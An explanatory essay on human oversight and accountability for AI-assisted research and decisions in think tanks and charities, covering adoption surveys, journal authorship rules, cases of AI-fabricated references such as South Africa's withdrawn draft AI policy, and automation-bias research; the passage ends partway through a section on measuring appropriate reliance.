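# Human oversight of AI-assisted research and decisions in research and advocacy organisations

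## How research and advocacy organisations use AI

Human oversight of AI-assisted work means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system contributes. Think tanks, research institutes, charities and campaign groups need it because many now use AI to find evidence, extract figures from documents, analyse data, draft text and rank options. They then publish the results or act on them under their own names.

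### What these organisations produce

*Let's hear it for the think tank nerds* (Cunliffe, 2025) describes think tanks at their most basic as places where politicians who have run out of ideas go to find some. Think tanks and research institutes write long reports, short briefs for officials and testimony for parliamentary committees. Charities and campaign groups also write reports, and they make public claims, for instance that evictions have doubled or that a law is failing. Many of these organisations also make decisions that matter a good deal to other people, such as which applicants receive a grant or which problem staff will work on next year.

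Research and advocacy organisations cannot compel ministers to act, so their influence depends on whether officials, journalists and donors believe them. Andrea Baertl argued in 2018 that credibility determines whether governments consult a think tank, whether the media treat its staff as experts and whether funders pay for it. *Building AI trust infrastructure for think tank research* (2026), an article from On Think Tanks, a network for people who work in such organisations, starts from her argument. Dan Baer, interim president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, similarly writes in *Mission over Model* (2026) that Carnegie's name has for decades been a mark of unbiased, rigorous and factual work.

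The think tanks in one Chinese index have produced an average of about 2,700 internal policy briefs, 2,200 research reports and 3,000 newspaper and online articles a year over the past decade, according to On Think Tanks. Readers who receive even a small part of this can't check much of it, so they rely on an organisation's reputation. A false figure therefore damages more than the claim it supported, because it gives opponents a reason to dismiss the organisation's true figures as well.

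### Eight steps from question to publication

The work that leads to a report or a decision falls into eight steps, and AI is used differently in each. In practice, projects return to earlier steps, and a small organisation may combine several.

1. Framing the question. Someone decides what to ask and what would count as an answer. A chatbot can summarise an unfamiliar field, suggest angles and narrow a vague commission.
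2. Searching. Staff look for studies, statistics and documents. AI search tools can match a query by meaning as well as by exact keywords, so that a search for "falling behind with the landlord" also finds papers on rent arrears.
3. Extracting data. Staff copy figures, dates, methods and quotations out of the documents into notes or a table. AI tools can read a large stack of files and fill in the table.
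4. Analysing. Staff work out what the material amounts to. AI can write statistical code, merge data sets and sort interview transcripts by theme. Baer gives the example of an archive of every EU foreign ministry's statements from 1998 to 2024, translated and searchable, which a policy institute could not previously have afforded to build.
5. Drafting. AI can produce anything from an outline to a complete text. An Iraqi organisation, iNNOV8, has published a research paper that its AI system generated under human supervision, as On Think Tanks' *DARA, trust and the next stage of AI in think tanks* (2026) recounts.
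6. Checking. Someone compares the claims with their sources and tests the arithmetic and the argument. AI tools can flag a missing reference or two figures that disagree, though a checking tool may share the blind spots of the tool that wrote the draft.
7. Deciding. People choose what to recommend, whom to fund or what to campaign on. AI can score, sort or shortlist the options.
8. Publishing. The organisation releases the work and adapts it for different audiences. AI can translate it, shorten it and rewrite it for social media.

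AI agents can carry out several of these steps in a row with little human input.

The most detailed record of AI use at each step of research comes from a trial in a British government research programme. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) report on ten researchers who tried three kinds of AI tool on 19 evidence products for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office between October 2024 and April 2025. Most of the products were reviews that allow six days of desk research. For each product, the researcher filled in a form recording which steps the tool was used for. Across the three tools, the forms record 15 uses for preliminary research, 15 for clarifying the scope of the question, 14 for literature search and only seven for writing. The researchers also found the tools less useful for judging the quality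 of sources.

In each of three polls, the ten researchers rated the tools highest on average for speed (between 3.2 and 4 out of 5) and lowest for quality (between 2.5 and 2.9). These scores are the impressions of ten people, and they are probably out of date because the tools have improved a good deal since April 2025. The pattern of use may last longer than the scores, with researchers using AI most at the start of the work, when choices about the question affect everything that follows.

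### Why fluent text can be false

Most of the tools in these steps use a large language model. RUSI's *Generative AI Policy* (2026), the internal rules of a British defence think tank, defines this as a type of generative AI that produces humanlike text in response to a prompt. Developers train the model on a very large body of text to estimate how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the words so far. To write, the software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure, perhaps a thousand times for a page. After the initial training, developers train the model further on human feedback, which makes its answers more useful and more polite.

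That basic procedure does not check the sentence against the facts. When many documents state the same fact, the likely next word is usually also the correct one, so models do well on subjects that people have written about at length. They are less reliable on details that few documents contain, such as the number of evictions in one borough in one quarter. A model's training data may include almost nothing about that number but countless sentences of the same form, so the model can still produce a plausible figure in a fluent sentence.

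Language models can fabricate references especially easily because references follow such a regular format. A common surname, a recent year, a sensible title and the name of a real journal make a convincing citation even if the paper doesn't exist. Fluent writing about housing law is some evidence that a human writer knows the subject, but it is much weaker evidence when a language model produced the text. On Think Tanks warns that researchers who know little about AI easily mistake fluent text for reliable analysis.

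Many current tools reduce the problem by first retrieving documents relevant to the question and giving them to the model to use in its answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The improvement can be large. Avis and colleagues describe two tests by Haman and Školník. In 2023, the pair asked ChatGPT to find papers for a literature review. Two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, and they advised researchers not to use it. Two years later, they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches the web before it writes, and found it so good at identifying real and influential papers that they reversed their advice.

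That is strong evidence against treating the failures of 2023 as a fixed property of AI, but weaker evidence that an AI-assisted report is sound. A paper can exist and still not support the sentence that cites it, and a tool can misread a table or miss the one study with contrary findings. Baer expects such errors to become subtler as models improve. Meanwhile, organisations have continued to publish reports with fabricated references.

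### How much they use it

In a study published in May 2026, researchers concluded that generative AI plays a rather small part in policy analysis at UK think tanks. They invited 554 analysts at 94 think tanks to answer a survey and interviewed eight in depth. Analysts used AI for menial tasks and to help with publication and dissemination, while people still came up with the ideas and formulated the policies, with only some help from AI. The analysts' biggest worry was that careless use would lower the quality of the analysis and so of the proposals built on it. Some were also concerned that their organisations had no concrete rules for using AI.

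The figure of 554 is the number of invitations, not responses, so it is little help in judging how reliable the findings are. The responses also predate publication, and AI tools change within months. Analysts are only part of a think tank's staff. On Think Tanks' *AI use in think tanks* summarises an earlier survey of think tank communicators, which found high levels of use. The two results are reasonably consistent if AI entered these organisations mainly through the communications team.

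AI use is similarly widespread but shallow among civil society groups elsewhere. CIVICUS, a global alliance of such groups, received 293 responses to a survey of its members. According to CIVICUS's *Civil Society Deployment of AI*, 63 respondents said that their organisations do not use AI. Of the 230 that do, more than half use it in very limited ways, and 49 use it for six or more tasks. Three quarters of the users apply it to research. Just over half use it for creating content, collecting data and administration, and a little over 45 per cent for analysing data and for fundraising, such as writing proposals. Among all respondents, 60 per cent worried about spreading misinformation and 56 per cent about privacy, but only 38 per cent of the users clearly stated that they consider such risks and try to address them.

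CIVICUS gives no response rate, and members interested in AI had more reason to reply, so the results describe 293 organisations rather than civil society at large. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), a preprint, also reports selective use, concentrated in content creation and data analysis, with people keeping oversight of the work that matters most to the mission.

Reported AI use is higher among British charities. The 2026 edition of the Charity Digital Skills Report, an annual survey, had 807 responses and put AI use at 79 per cent, but it is unclear how much use that represents. UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026) describes these charities as "routinely using AI", whereas BHP's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026), an accountancy firm's summary, says they use it "in some form", which could include a charity where one person uses it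 to edit emails. In March, when the survey had a little over 240 responses, Amar's *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down* (2026) reported 88 per cent, perhaps because the keenest users answered first. Amar, who co-wrote the full report, gives 61 per cent for 2024 and 76 per cent for 2025. Together with the final 79 per cent, these figures suggest that adoption did slow in 2026, though the three samples may not be comparable.

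A much larger discrepancy appeared in 2024, when the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, asked trustees whether their charities used AI in their operations. Three per cent said yes (May, 2024, *Just 3% of trustees say their charity is using AI in operations*). Even among charities with an income of £1 million or more, the figure was 8 per cent. Respondents to both surveys could have answered honestly. People who fill in a survey about digital skills are more likely than most to use digital tools, and trustees, who govern a charity but often do not work in it, may not know what the staff do.

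Managers may not know how much their staff use AI either. On Think Tanks' *Walking the talk* describes think tank staff who quietly use it to draft memos, summarise interviews or analyse survey data. Organisations can also have a reason to hide their use from funders. One Sri Lankan respondent told CIVICUS that their organisation uses ChatGPT to improve the English of its funding proposals, and that funders tend to reject proposals when they recognise AI wording. Survey figures miss hidden use but are also inflated by self-selection, and no one has shown which effect is larger. It seems safe to say that most organisations that answer such surveys use AI, mainly for research and work on text, and that the exact percentages deserve little trust.

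There is even less evidence on the use of AI in making decisions. CIVICUS gives no figures for the use of AI to rank applicants or priorities. Its respondents report using AI to write funding proposals, and some funders probably use AI to read them, but these surveys do not show how many.

Baer's account of Carnegie, which has nearly 300 researchers, offers no measurements. He writes for himself and calls his views weakly held. He sees early signs that funders will expect AI to make research faster, and thinks the funders are mistaken. Much of what Carnegie has published explains an issue or brings together what others have found, and AI now does both well. He therefore expects Carnegie to publish less and to put more of its effort into fieldwork, primary research and arguments that challenge the accepted view. He would also like researchers to do far more with data, which he says would affect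 every stage from framing to fact-checking and require considerable training. The disagreement with funders matters for oversight because a funder who wants the same report in half the time may also be halving the time available to check it.

Few charities have Carnegie's staff or money. A hypothetical housing charity with ten employees, for example, has to publish a report with 60 references and decide which of 200 grant applications to fund. Its staff use AI to find studies, extract figures and draft chapters of the report, and to summarise and rank the applications. The charity has no fact-checker or data specialist, but someone there will have to answer a journalist who questions a figure or an applicant who asks why they were not funded.

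## What it means for a person to be accountable for AI-assisted work

The person or organisation accountable for a result must explain it to others, and must correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. When a journalist questions one of a housing charity's figures, the charity has to answer, whether a person or an AI tool copied the figure from the source.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Parliament is such a forum for a minister. The charity has several forums, including newspapers, funders and the applicants it turns down, and they may want different things from it.

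### Cause, blame and legal liability

People also use "responsible" to mean causing something, deserving blame or being legally liable, and they often switch between these meanings when arguing about AI.

A person or tool is causally responsible for an error if they produced it. Suppose an AI tool swaps two columns in a table of evictions, so that a fall between 2023 and 2024 appears as a rise. The tool caused the false claim but cannot answer for it to a journalist or the charity's trustees, whereas the head of research can, even though she did not work on the table.

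Moral blame depends on whether someone acted badly without a good excuse. If a charity correctly copies a ministry's statistic and the ministry revises it a month later, nobody at the charity deserves blame, but the charity still has to correct its report. A researcher who pastes in 60 AI-generated references without opening any of them does deserve blame for carelessness, even if all 60 papers happen to exist and support the text, leaving nothing to correct.

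Legal liability is a matter of what a court can enforce. In England, an employer is generally liable for a libel that an employee publishes in the course of the job, even if the managers did nothing wrong. The opposite is more common in research, where a misread study or an exaggerated trend usually breaks no law and the organisation has to answer for it anyway. (EU law has a further notion, editorial responsibility, for whoever is legally answerable for publishing a text.)

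Organisations sometimes do only part of what accountability requires. In May 2025, the Trump administration released a report on children's health that cited nonexistent studies. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and a revised version appeared within hours, according to the news site iAfrica. The administration corrected the document but did not explain how the studies got into it.

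### The argument in journals' authorship rules

Academic journals had to decide early who answers for AI-generated text, because a few researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release in November 2022. Two bodies wrote the rules that many journals now follow. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets criteria for authorship, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors and publishers on misconduct. Both reason in roughly the same way:

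1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI system cannot answer for the work.
3. Therefore, an AI system cannot be an author.
4. Therefore, humans are responsible for whatever the AI system contributed.

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the text or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. The last criterion requires authors to ensure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved. They don't need to know every answer in advance, but they must make sure that someone finds it.

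COPE and ICMJE both hold that an AI system cannot be accountable for work, but they support the claim differently. COPE (2023) points out that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. That is true under present law, but the law could change, as legislators have already made companies legal persons. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* simply states that chatbots cannot be responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality.

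Being accountable for work means explaining it, correcting mistakes in it and facing consequences for it. An AI system can produce an explanation on request, though this may be a plausible story rather than a record of how the system reached its answer. It can often fix a mistake once someone points it out. But nobody can impose consequences on it, because it has no job, money or professional standing to lose. The company that built it has money and standing to lose, but never agreed to answer for the charity's report.

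It follows that an AI system cannot be an author. Concluding that humans are responsible for what it wrote, as ICMJE does with a "therefore", also requires the premise that somebody must answer for every part of a published work. Without that premise, nobody may be responsible for the parts the AI system wrote.

Authors' accountability for AI-assisted work is a rule that journals can impose because they control publication. COPE's 2025 retraction guidelines tell journals to retract work when accountability is uncertain, according to a summary by Library Learning Space (2025). COPE also holds authors fully responsible for the parts that an AI tool produced. ICMJE warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct. Researchers who find these terms unfair can choose not to use AI or not to publish.

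ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. According to ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, humans are "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of AI-assisted content because AI can produce output that sounds authoritative but is wrong, incomplete or biased. This is a good reason to check the output, but a weaker reason for holding humans responsible, since authors would have to answer for their paper even if the tool never made a mistake.

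Neither body's conclusion settles which human must answer for the work. ICMJE comes closest when it asks each author to be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for which parts. But think tanks and charities often publish under the organisation's name alone, and the director who signs off a report may have done none of the research. General supervision does not make someone an author under ICMJE's criteria, yet the director is the person a minister or journalist will ask for. These organisations therefore cannot rely on the journals' rules alone. They have to decide who owns each piece of work, meaning the one named person who answers for how AI was used in it and which AI output was accepted.

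### Answering for what you do not understand

One objection is that it seems unfair to demand that a person explain a large language model's output. Nobody, including the developers, can fully explain why the model wrote one sentence and not another.

The objection confuses understanding how the tool arrived at a sentence with understanding whether the sentence is true. If an AI tool reports that evictions in a borough rose by 12 per cent, the journalist wants to know where the number comes from and whether it is right. The researcher can check this by opening the official table and doing the sum. She does not need to understand neural networks to do that, just as she does not need to understand how memory works to check what a witness told her against the court file.

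Research has never required each author to understand everything. A doctor who runs a clinical trial may be unable to follow the statistician's model, and ICMJE allows for this by asking authors to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions. But the doctor can reasonably rely on the statistician partly because the statistician has also agreed to answer for the paper and has a career to lose. When an AI tool does the statistics, there is no second accountable person, so the doctor has to check the analysis herself or find someone who can.

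I think the objection succeeds in one kind of case, which is common in decisions. Suppose an AI tool gives each of the 200 grant applications a score out of 100, and the charity rejects everyone below 60. An applicant who scored 58 asks why they were rejected. If the only available reason is the score, no one at the charity can explain the decision, and naming a member of staff as accountable does not help. The charity would have to judge the application again on grounds that a person can state, or stop using the score to reject people.

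The objection therefore limits what a person should accept from an AI system. She can answer for a claim or ranking if she can test it by some means other than asking the tool whether it is correct.

### Four conditions for real accountability

To be meaningfully accountable for AI-assisted work, a person must be able to explain it, recognise when it is wrong, and stop or correct it. If they can't, putting their name on a form makes them accountable only on paper. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it.

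- Knowledge: she knows what AI contributed, from which sources, and what the tool tends to get wrong. If a colleague hands her a chapter without mentioning that a chatbot found the references, she will read them as references that a colleague has read.
- Time: she has enough hours for the checks that the work requires. At 15 minutes each, comparing the charity's 60 references with the text takes 15 hours. Reading 200 applications for ten minutes each takes more than 33.
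- Competence: she can recognise an error when she looks at one. A good editor who has never worked on housing may not notice that a chapter confuses eviction notices with evictions.
- Power to reject: she can send the work back, delay it or stop it, and will not suffer for doing so. An assistant who finds a false figure the night before the launch has little power if the director has already briefed the press.

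If any one of these is missing, the other three are of little use. For example, a housing expert with a free week and full authority cannot ask the right questions about AI use that she hasn't been told about.

The four conditions are necessary, but someone can meet them all and still not check the work because they are lazy, tired or overconfident. Some experiments suggest that people check automated advice more carefully when they expect to justify their performance, but the conditions describe only what a person is in a position to do. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

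A similar list appears in the human rights field, where human rights impact assessments study how a company's operations or a new law may affect people's rights. *No Walkovers*, an article from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) that followed a roundtable in June 2026, lists what human oversight of these assessments requires when the assessors use AI. The assessors need expertise in human rights law, an understanding of the tools' scope and limits, and the "ability, resources and influence" to override or reject the tools' output. Time is presumably among the resources, but it is worth listing separately because it is the condition that a manager can remove without changing anyone's job description.

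BIICL goes beyond the four conditions by asking for a designated person to be involved at every stage, from the scope of the study to its follow-up. It calls this "human-in-command" and rejects arrangements in which humans only review the AI's output. This matters in BIICL's field because AI tools may miss harms that no one has documented before, and a reviewer who reads only the finished draft will see nothing in it to show that a group of workers is missing.

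BIICL also wants assessors to record which tools they used, what the AI identified, whether the reviewer agreed and the final decision, and to monitor how often reviewers override the tools. These are sensible ways to check whether oversight happens in practice. However, the article is an expert's opinion and reports no test of its recommendations. BIICL also asks reviewers to understand the tools' "decision logic", which is not possible in any detail for a large language model. Asking them to know where a tool usually fails is more realistic.

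### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have developed a more general account called "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners argued that a human who presses a button whenever a screen lights up does not meaningfully control the weapon. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and the person has made that process their own.

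Tracking requires the system, including the people and rules around it, to respond to the moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of the situation. The charity wants to give grants where the need is greatest. If its AI tool ranks well-written applications above badly written ones from needier areas, the ranking is tracking the quality of the English. The charity can test for this by doubling the number of families at risk of eviction stated in one application and checking whether the ranking changes. It can then restore the original number, improve only the prose and check the ranking again.

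Tracing requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who meets two requirements. This person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A grants manager who believes that "the computer decides" fails the second requirement, even if she knows the software well.

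Tracing overlaps with the knowledge condition and adds an attitude that is not among the four conditions. It does not directly guarantee anyone the time or authority to reject a result. Tracking also goes beyond the four conditions, because it applies to the whole arrangement and not just to the reviewer. Suppose the tool picks 40 applications out of 200 and the grants manager reads those 40 carefully. She meets all four conditions for every application she sees, but she cannot help a needy applicant whom the tool ranked 41st.

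The two philosophers were thinking of weapons and self-driving cars, which may act before anyone can intervene. A charity can almost always wait a day before it publishes a report or rejects an applicant. The charity should therefore find meaningful human control easier to achieve, and it has less excuse for failing to do so.

### How responsibility becomes unclear

People nevertheless often find it hard to say who is responsible when AI-assisted work goes wrong. There are three well-known accounts of why.

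In 2004, Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm for which it seems no one can justly be blamed. We normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about its behaviour and had enough control over it. The manufacturer of a conventional machine fixes its behaviour in advance, and an operator who follows the manual can predict it. A machine that learns acts on rules that no programmer wrote, and it may keep changing them in use. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer or the operator, because neither can predict or control such a machine well enough.

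The description fits a language model quite well, since its developers did not write the rule that produced a given false reference and the user could not have predicted it. It fits the publication of that reference badly, because anyone could have looked the paper up before the charity published the reference. Matthias's gap is a more serious possibility where the output takes effect immediately, such as when a charity's chatbot gives a tenant wrong advice.

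The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. In the charity's case, a researcher runs the search, a freelancer edits the chapter, a designer redraws the chart and the director approves the finished work. Each assumes that somebody else has checked the figures against their sources. Unlike in Matthias's account, the knowledge and control needed to prevent the error did exist, but they were spread over four people. AI makes the problem worse because it adds a contributor that nobody can question, and its part in the work may be invisible to the next person who handles it.

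Blame can also land on the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that in automated systems the nearest human operator often serves as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who run it. If the charity gives a junior officer four hours to "review" the AI's ranking of 200 applications, she has 72 seconds for each. When a rejected applicant later shows that the tool misread his accounts, the charity can truthfully say that a human reviewed the decision.

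Many philosophers doubt that AI creates a new kind of responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard has argued that our existing practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with AI. In practice, research and advocacy organisations create most such gaps themselves and can close them. Somebody decided to use the tool, to leave its use undeclared, to allow four hours for the review or to let everyone assume that someone else had checked. The people who made those decisions can answer for them even if no one can explain the tool's output. Gaube and colleagues accept that several people may have to share oversight, but they insist that an organisation explicitly assign each of them a task.

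I find this reply largely convincing, with two reservations. First, naming an accountable person closes the gap only if that person also has the knowledge, time, competence and power to do the job. Otherwise, the organisation has only chosen in advance who will take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. Second, some errors would escape any reasonable check. Nobody deserves blame for those, but the organisation can still explain what it did, correct the text and compensate anyone it harmed.

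### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's government published a Cabinet-approved draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. Article One, a civil rights group, then wrote a letter identifying at least six of the 67 sources in the bibliography as AI fabrications, and the news outlet News24 reported on the fictitious references. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy on 26 April. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news service SAnews, reports his view that the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification. He added that the lapse proved the need for "vigilant human oversight" of AI.

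Several people and bodies were then said to be answerable for different things. Malatsi said his department had not met an acceptable standard, and he promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. On 28 April, he wrote to the parliamentary committee that oversees the department. According to Moyo (2026), in *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*, he told its chair that the department should account to Parliament for the outcome of an internal investigation, and asked for a hearing once the investigation was complete. Two days later, the department's director-general suspended two unnamed officials as a precaution.

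The African National Congress (ANC), which governs in coalition with Malatsi's party, demanded that the minister himself appear before Parliament and name those responsible. iAfrica's *Two South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* points out that the ANC did not mention that its own Cabinet members and the president had also approved the policy.

This is an almost pure case of the problem of many hands. The draft passed through its drafters, those in charge of quality assurance, the minister's office and the Cabinet before an outside group found the false sources. In September, Malatsi told the Daily Maverick newspaper that his office had given robust feedback on the drafts but "didn't interrogate the bibliography", according to iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. He had assumed that honest officials would not rely on AI without declaring it.

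Measured against the four conditions, Malatsi had the power to reject the draft, as he showed within days of the exposure. A competent assistant spending five minutes on each of the 67 sources could check whether they exist in less than six hours. His office did not know that AI had supplied some of them, but it could have asked. Malatsi concludes that relying on AI is unethical only when people do not declare it. A declaration would have told his office about the AI use, but it would not have corrected the false references. He also recommends vigilance down to the last comma. No minister can check every document that closely, but a minister can refuse to sign until a named person confirms having opened each source.

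The suspended officials may have been at fault, or they may only have been the people closest to the failure, depending on what the investigation finds. If they pasted in references they had never looked up, the right people were suspended. But Elish's description would fit them rather well if their superiors had given them no rules on AI and no time to check.

The Department of Home Affairs had a similar scandal in the same week, over fabricated references in a white paper on immigration. It too suspended two officials. iAfrica's *Two South African Home Affairs Officials Suspended After AI Hallucinations* reports that the department also hired one law firm to manage the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document it had produced since ChatGPT's release. The department promised to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process, which would fix a gap that was its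 own responsibility. Less impressively, it argued that the false references did not affect the policy because the body of the text never cited them. If so, the paper listed sources it had not used.

Parliament has had trouble acting as a forum. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November 2026, officials redrafting the AI policy told the communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it. Withdrawing a document and suspending staff are consequences, but a committee also needs to be able to question someone who is allowed to answer.

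### The academics and the Australian Senate

In 2023, a group of accounting academics made serious allegations against large accounting firms in a submission to an Australian Senate inquiry into the consulting industry. Some of the allegations were false, the Guardian reported in November. The submission said that KPMG had audited the Commonwealth Bank during a financial planning scandal, but KPMG had never audited the bank. It also said that the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed construction company, were suing Deloitte over its audit, but Deloitte had never been Probuild's auditor. One of the academics, an emeritus professor, had used Google's Bard chatbot for the research. He admitted this in a letter to the Senate, and the whole team apologised to the firms.

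This case shows how the senses of responsibility differ. Bard generated the allegations, so it was a cause of the error. The professor who used it without checking the results deserves some blame. The firms probably could not have sued anyone for defamation, because parliamentary privilege protects submissions to an inquiry. But the whole team was accountable because they had all put their names to the text, and they accepted that accountability by apologising together.

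The case also shows that a person can meet the four conditions and still fail to check. The writers were specialists in the field, so they could recognise a false claim about an audit, and they had full power over their text. One of the errors would have taken a few minutes to find, because a bank's annual report names its auditor. The co-authors may not have known that Bard was used, but the professor who used it did.

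The academics wanted tighter regulation of the big firms, and their false allegations gave those firms a legitimate grievance.

### Amnesty's protest images

In 2023, Amnesty International faced criticism for AI-generated pictures that its Norwegian branch posted on social media to mark the second anniversary of the 2021 Colombian protests, which the police had met with violence. One showed police dragging away a woman draped in the Colombian flag. The Guardian reported that the stripes of the flag were in the wrong order and the police uniforms were out of date. The images were labelled as AI-generated in a small note. Amnesty said it had wanted to protect real protesters from state reprisals. After photojournalists and others objected, it removed the pictures, saying it did not want the controversy to distract from the victims and their calls for justice.

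Amnesty knew who had made the images and that AI was involved, so there was little responsibility gap. The wrong flag suggests a lack of competence, because someone who knew Colombia well would have noticed it. It is harder to say to whom Amnesty was answerable.

Readers are the most obvious people to answer to. They rely on a human rights organisation to show them real events, and a realistic image looks like evidence even when small print labels it an illustration. Amnesty had documented real abuses by the Colombian police, and an invented photograph can cast doubt on those findings.

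Funders are a second forum, and usually the most powerful one, because they can stop paying. Writers on charities call accountability to funders "upward" accountability. Funders can reasonably ask whether a campaign is honest and whether it does any good, but their interests can differ from the public's. For example, a funder who mainly wants visible results may welcome a striking picture without asking where it came from.

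Amnesty was also accountable to the protesters it was speaking for, which is called "downward" accountability. It defended the images by saying they protected the protesters' safety. Safety is a serious reason for not showing their faces but a weaker one for inventing the scene, since Amnesty could have blurred the faces in real photographs or commissioned a drawing that no one would mistake for a photograph. The protesters also had an interest in people believing what had happened to them, and the images put that at risk.

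I think these forums have authority over different questions. Neither a funder nor a grateful beneficiary can excuse an organisation from telling its readers the truth. If making a point would expose someone to danger or embarrassment, the decision is mainly that person's, however much readers would like to see a face. If the housing charity wants a picture of an evicted family for its cover, it must not mislead readers about what the picture is, and it owes the family a say in how they appear. Tenants cannot withdraw a grant or publish a critical article as easily as a foundation or a newspaper can, so the charity will have little real accountability to them unless it shows them the pages about them before publication and is prepared to change those pages.

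## Automation bias and over-reliance

A person can have the knowledge, time, competence and power to reject an AI tool's output and still accept it when it is wrong. One common reason is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in many other jobs, including teaching and medicine.

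### What the terms mean

Suppose the housing charity's AI tool reports 1,240 evictions in a borough, but the council's table gives 1,420. The tool has been right for months, so the research officer may not open the table. This is complacency, because she no longer monitors the tool closely enough to notice when it fails. Or she may open the table, see 1,420 and decide that the tool must have found a later edition. This is a clear case of automation bias, because she has contrary evidence but gives it less weight than the tool's answer.

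Either way, the charity publishes the wrong figure, and the officer has over-relied on the tool. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong when the person could have known it was wrong. It is a behaviour, and complacency, automation bias and being in a hurry are possible explanations for it. If the council's own table were wrong and the officer had no other source, she would publish a false figure without over-relying on anything. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is correct.

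Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a rule that makes the officer open every table deals with complacency but does not help if she explains away what she finds there.

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Someone who spots a false figure but does not dare to change it meets only the first requirement. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people often fail to meet the first requirement as well.

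How much people say they trust an AI system is only a rough guide to how they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who expressed more trust in an AI system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and made less use of the underlying evidence (−0.29). Trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in following advice and 8 per cent of the variation in using evidence. Asking staff whether they trust an AI system therefore tells an organisation little about how well they check its output.

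### The cockpit experiments

The idea of automation bias comes mainly from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's work on automated aids for pilots. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students in a simulated flight task had to respond to events on a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced the events. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed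 it in about 65 per cent of cases.

Professional pilots did not do much better in a simulator study published the year before. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave experienced airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire while the engine's other instruments showed normal readings. The pilots who received the warning shut the engine down, although they had generally said that a warning message alone would not be enough. Many later remembered seeing a second sign of fire that had never appeared.

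Parasuraman and colleagues showed in 1993 that complacency depends on what else a person has to do. Their participants watched an automated engine monitor for failures while doing two other tasks, and they missed far more failures when the monitor's reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the monitor was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. A policy analyst who checks an AI-written summary between two meetings is closer to the multitasking condition.

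Both errors have equivalents in research. The officer who copies the figure of 1,240 commits an error of commission. If an AI search tool fails to return the one study with contrary findings, and she writes that no such study exists, she commits an error of omission. A checker can find the first error by opening the source, but can't find the second this way because the draft doesn't cite the missing study.

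### Measuring appropriate reliance

The share of correct final answers does not show whether a person relied on the AI appropriately. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two measures for cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. The person first gives her own answer, then sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which uses the measures, sets out the calculation:

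- Relative AI reliance looks at all the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance looks at all the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which she kept her right answer.

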